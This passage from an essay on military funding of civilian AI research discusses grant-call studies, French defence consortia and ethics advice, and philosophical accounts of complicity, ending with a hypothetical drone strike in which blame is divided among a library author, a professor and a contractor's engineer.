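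The test thus protects civilians only as far as the law does. Johns and colleagues also count every refusal as a failure. The best models answered 95.4% of the questions correctly, but this score has no threshold, because nobody has decided whether a planning tool that gets one rule in 20 wrong is safe enough. Choosing the right answer from three options is also much easier than applying the rule to unclear night-time video.

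### Research agendas, publication and dissent

Military partners may also influence what researchers work on. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 US military calls for research grant applications issued between 2007 and 2023. They searched and sorted them by computer, then read a selection closely.

They found military aims even in calls for basic research, which is supposed to have no particular application. One fellowship offered money for "blue sky" research but required it to be relevant to long-term national security. In a call for work on laser sensors, the army suggested that the results could help to aim artillery.

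Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, the funder praises a technique, names a weakness that limits its use in war, and offers money to fix it. Robustness fits this pattern. In calls from 2017 and 2018, funders criticised the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. By 2020, a call on adversarial machine learning described the technology as a success but acknowledged that tiny disturbances could easily defeat it.

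The grant calls are good evidence of what the military wanted, but weaker evidence that it changed what researchers did. They don't show which projects were funded, and Widder and colleagues describe their findings as indicative. Universities also influenced the military, which often took up techniques shortly after they became popular in academic research. A stronger study would compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one.

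In the French consortia, contractors influence research by choosing use cases. If they share the emphasis on robustness that Schmid and colleagues found in one German institute's military projects, they might neglect explainability, but CSIA lists it among its aims. The partners' spending on each topic would be better evidence, but they have not published it.

Some universities protect the freedom to publish even when they depend on military money. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the US Department of Defense. Since 1988, its policy has normally let academic departments accept such money only if they remain free to publish. The university allows restricted work in some separate units, and elsewhere by exception. It has also interpreted "non-weapons research" broadly, including Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, because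 the university itself had not mounted any weapons on it.

There is little public evidence about dissent within the consortia. The protests at Google over Project Maven concerned the company's own military contract, not a civilian research project with a contractor as a partner. The lack of public protest in France does not show that everyone there agrees, because people who object may not join such projects. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives scientists "moral wiggle room", because they can regard their work as unconnected with war. A civilian label on a joint project could have the same effect.

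Official ethics advice in France also puts little weight on refusal. In its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (an opinion on the armed forces' use of AI), the defence ministry's ethics committee says citizens and companies should take an active part in defence. It opposes banning any line of military AI research in advance, partly because France needs to understand weapons its enemies might use, but it wants researchers to consider what their results could lead to.

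### What makes someone complicit

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. If an army uses a robust classifier in a lawful and justified attack, the researchers who made it robust are not complicit. People who think all autonomous weapons are wrong will see complicity even in this case, but they first have to defend that view. Responsibility is clearer when most people agree that the attack was wrong.

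In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz concludes that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own share made a difference. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which about a thousand aircraft took part. The fire would have been almost the same if any one of them had been absent, so if people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any crew member would have been responsible for the destruction. Responsibility is harder to judge for people who help a group without sharing its aim, such as a supplier who would be just as happy to sell to someone else.

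Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causes. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, published in 2013, they argue that complicity requires a contribution that could at least potentially have been essential to the wrong. They express how much blame it deserves in a formula, which can be written as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

where *B* is how bad the wrong is and *C* is how much the person contributed, including how central and how close to the wrong the contribution was. *S* is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the person's responsibility for their own act, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and what they knew or should have known.

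Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula's structure is useful. *R* appears in both terms, so someone who could not have foreseen any wrong is not to blame. Someone who foresaw it but did not want it has an *S* of zero but can still be to blame through the first term, so "I only wanted to make the camera reliable" is an incomplete defence.

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can sometimes be the right choice. They discuss the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid workers fed and treated refugees while some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. By leaving, the aid workers would have stopped helping the killers but abandoned people who needed help. A researcher who makes a weapon more accurate could offer a similar justification, if the work does reduce harm.

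Many people in such a position argue that someone else would have done the work anyway. Bernard Williams made this problem famous in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who cares only about consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored how closely people's actions are connected to their convictions.

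Replaceability is partly a question of fact. If a substitute would need six months to catch up, refusing the work prevents whatever harm it would have done in those six months. Substitutes may also be less careful or demand more money. Kutz argues that being replaceable does not excuse a person who intentionally takes part, because other people's willingness to do wrong does not change what that person did.

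The argument also rules out credit for making weapons safer. If someone else would have done equally good work, a researcher's participation did not save any lives. Researchers who want that credit have to claim that a substitute would have done worse, which contradicts the claim that it made no difference who did the work.

### Three people and one attack

Suppose the retrained detector runs on an armed drone and misidentifies a farm vehicle as a missile battery. The commander skips a check that the laws of war require, and the attack kills three people. A programmer wrote the open-source robustness library used to build the detector, a university professor improved the method in a consortium with the contractor, and an engineer at the contractor adapted it for the drone.

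The programmer who wrote the library made a real but remote contribution, because thousands of people may use the library and several others had to act before it could affect the drone. Another library would probably have served almost as well. The programmer could have foreseen that some army would use the code, given that IBM's robustness library ended up in a Pentagon test suite, but could not have foreseen this attack. The programmer also shared no purpose with the commander. The programmer therefore bears little or no blame on either Kutz's account or Lepora and Goodin's. The programmer would be more to blame after spending months fixing bugs for a customer known to attack civilians, because the contribution would be closer and the harm easier to foresee.

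The professor in the consortium, like the programmer, wanted a reliable civilian product and did not share the commander's purpose. But the professor knew that a partner sold weapons. The French ethics committee expects armies to use AI that was "initially designed and developed for civil purposes", so military use was foreseeable even if nobody in the project mentioned it. The professor was also harder to replace than the programmer, because contractors join consortia partly for expertise they can't download.

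The professor therefore bears more responsibility than the programmer, though still little for this particular attack. How much depends largely on what the professor could have influenced. Before signing, the university could have asked for contractual safeguards, such as limits on use or a right to withdraw. A doctoral student in the same laboratory, who needs the salary to finish a thesis, had less choice and so bears less responsibility.

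If the consortium had named defence as one of its sectors, as Confiance.ai did, the professor would have intentionally taken part in making AI for defence. On Kutz's account, that would make the professor accountable for more of what the group does together, but an illegal attack was not part of the project.

The engineer who adapted the method made the closest contribution to the attack, and the easiest to connect with it. The engineer knew that the product was a weapon, chose the data and the alarm threshold, and saw the test results. The engineer also shared the army's aim of destroying missile batteries, but did not share in the commander's decision to skip the check. Another engineer might have taken the job and chosen a different threshold, so being replaceable does not excuse this engineer's choices.

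The ethics committee holds that an AI system can never bear responsibility. It wants the responsibilities of manufacturers, programmers, users and commanders to be clearly defined, but does not say how to divide them. In this example, blame depends largely on what the engineer told the army. If the engineer reported that the new version would wrongly mark 20 farm vehicles instead of two, the commander knew why the check mattered and bears most of the blame. If the engineer mentioned only the eight additional batteries, the engineer hid the risk that led to the three deaths.
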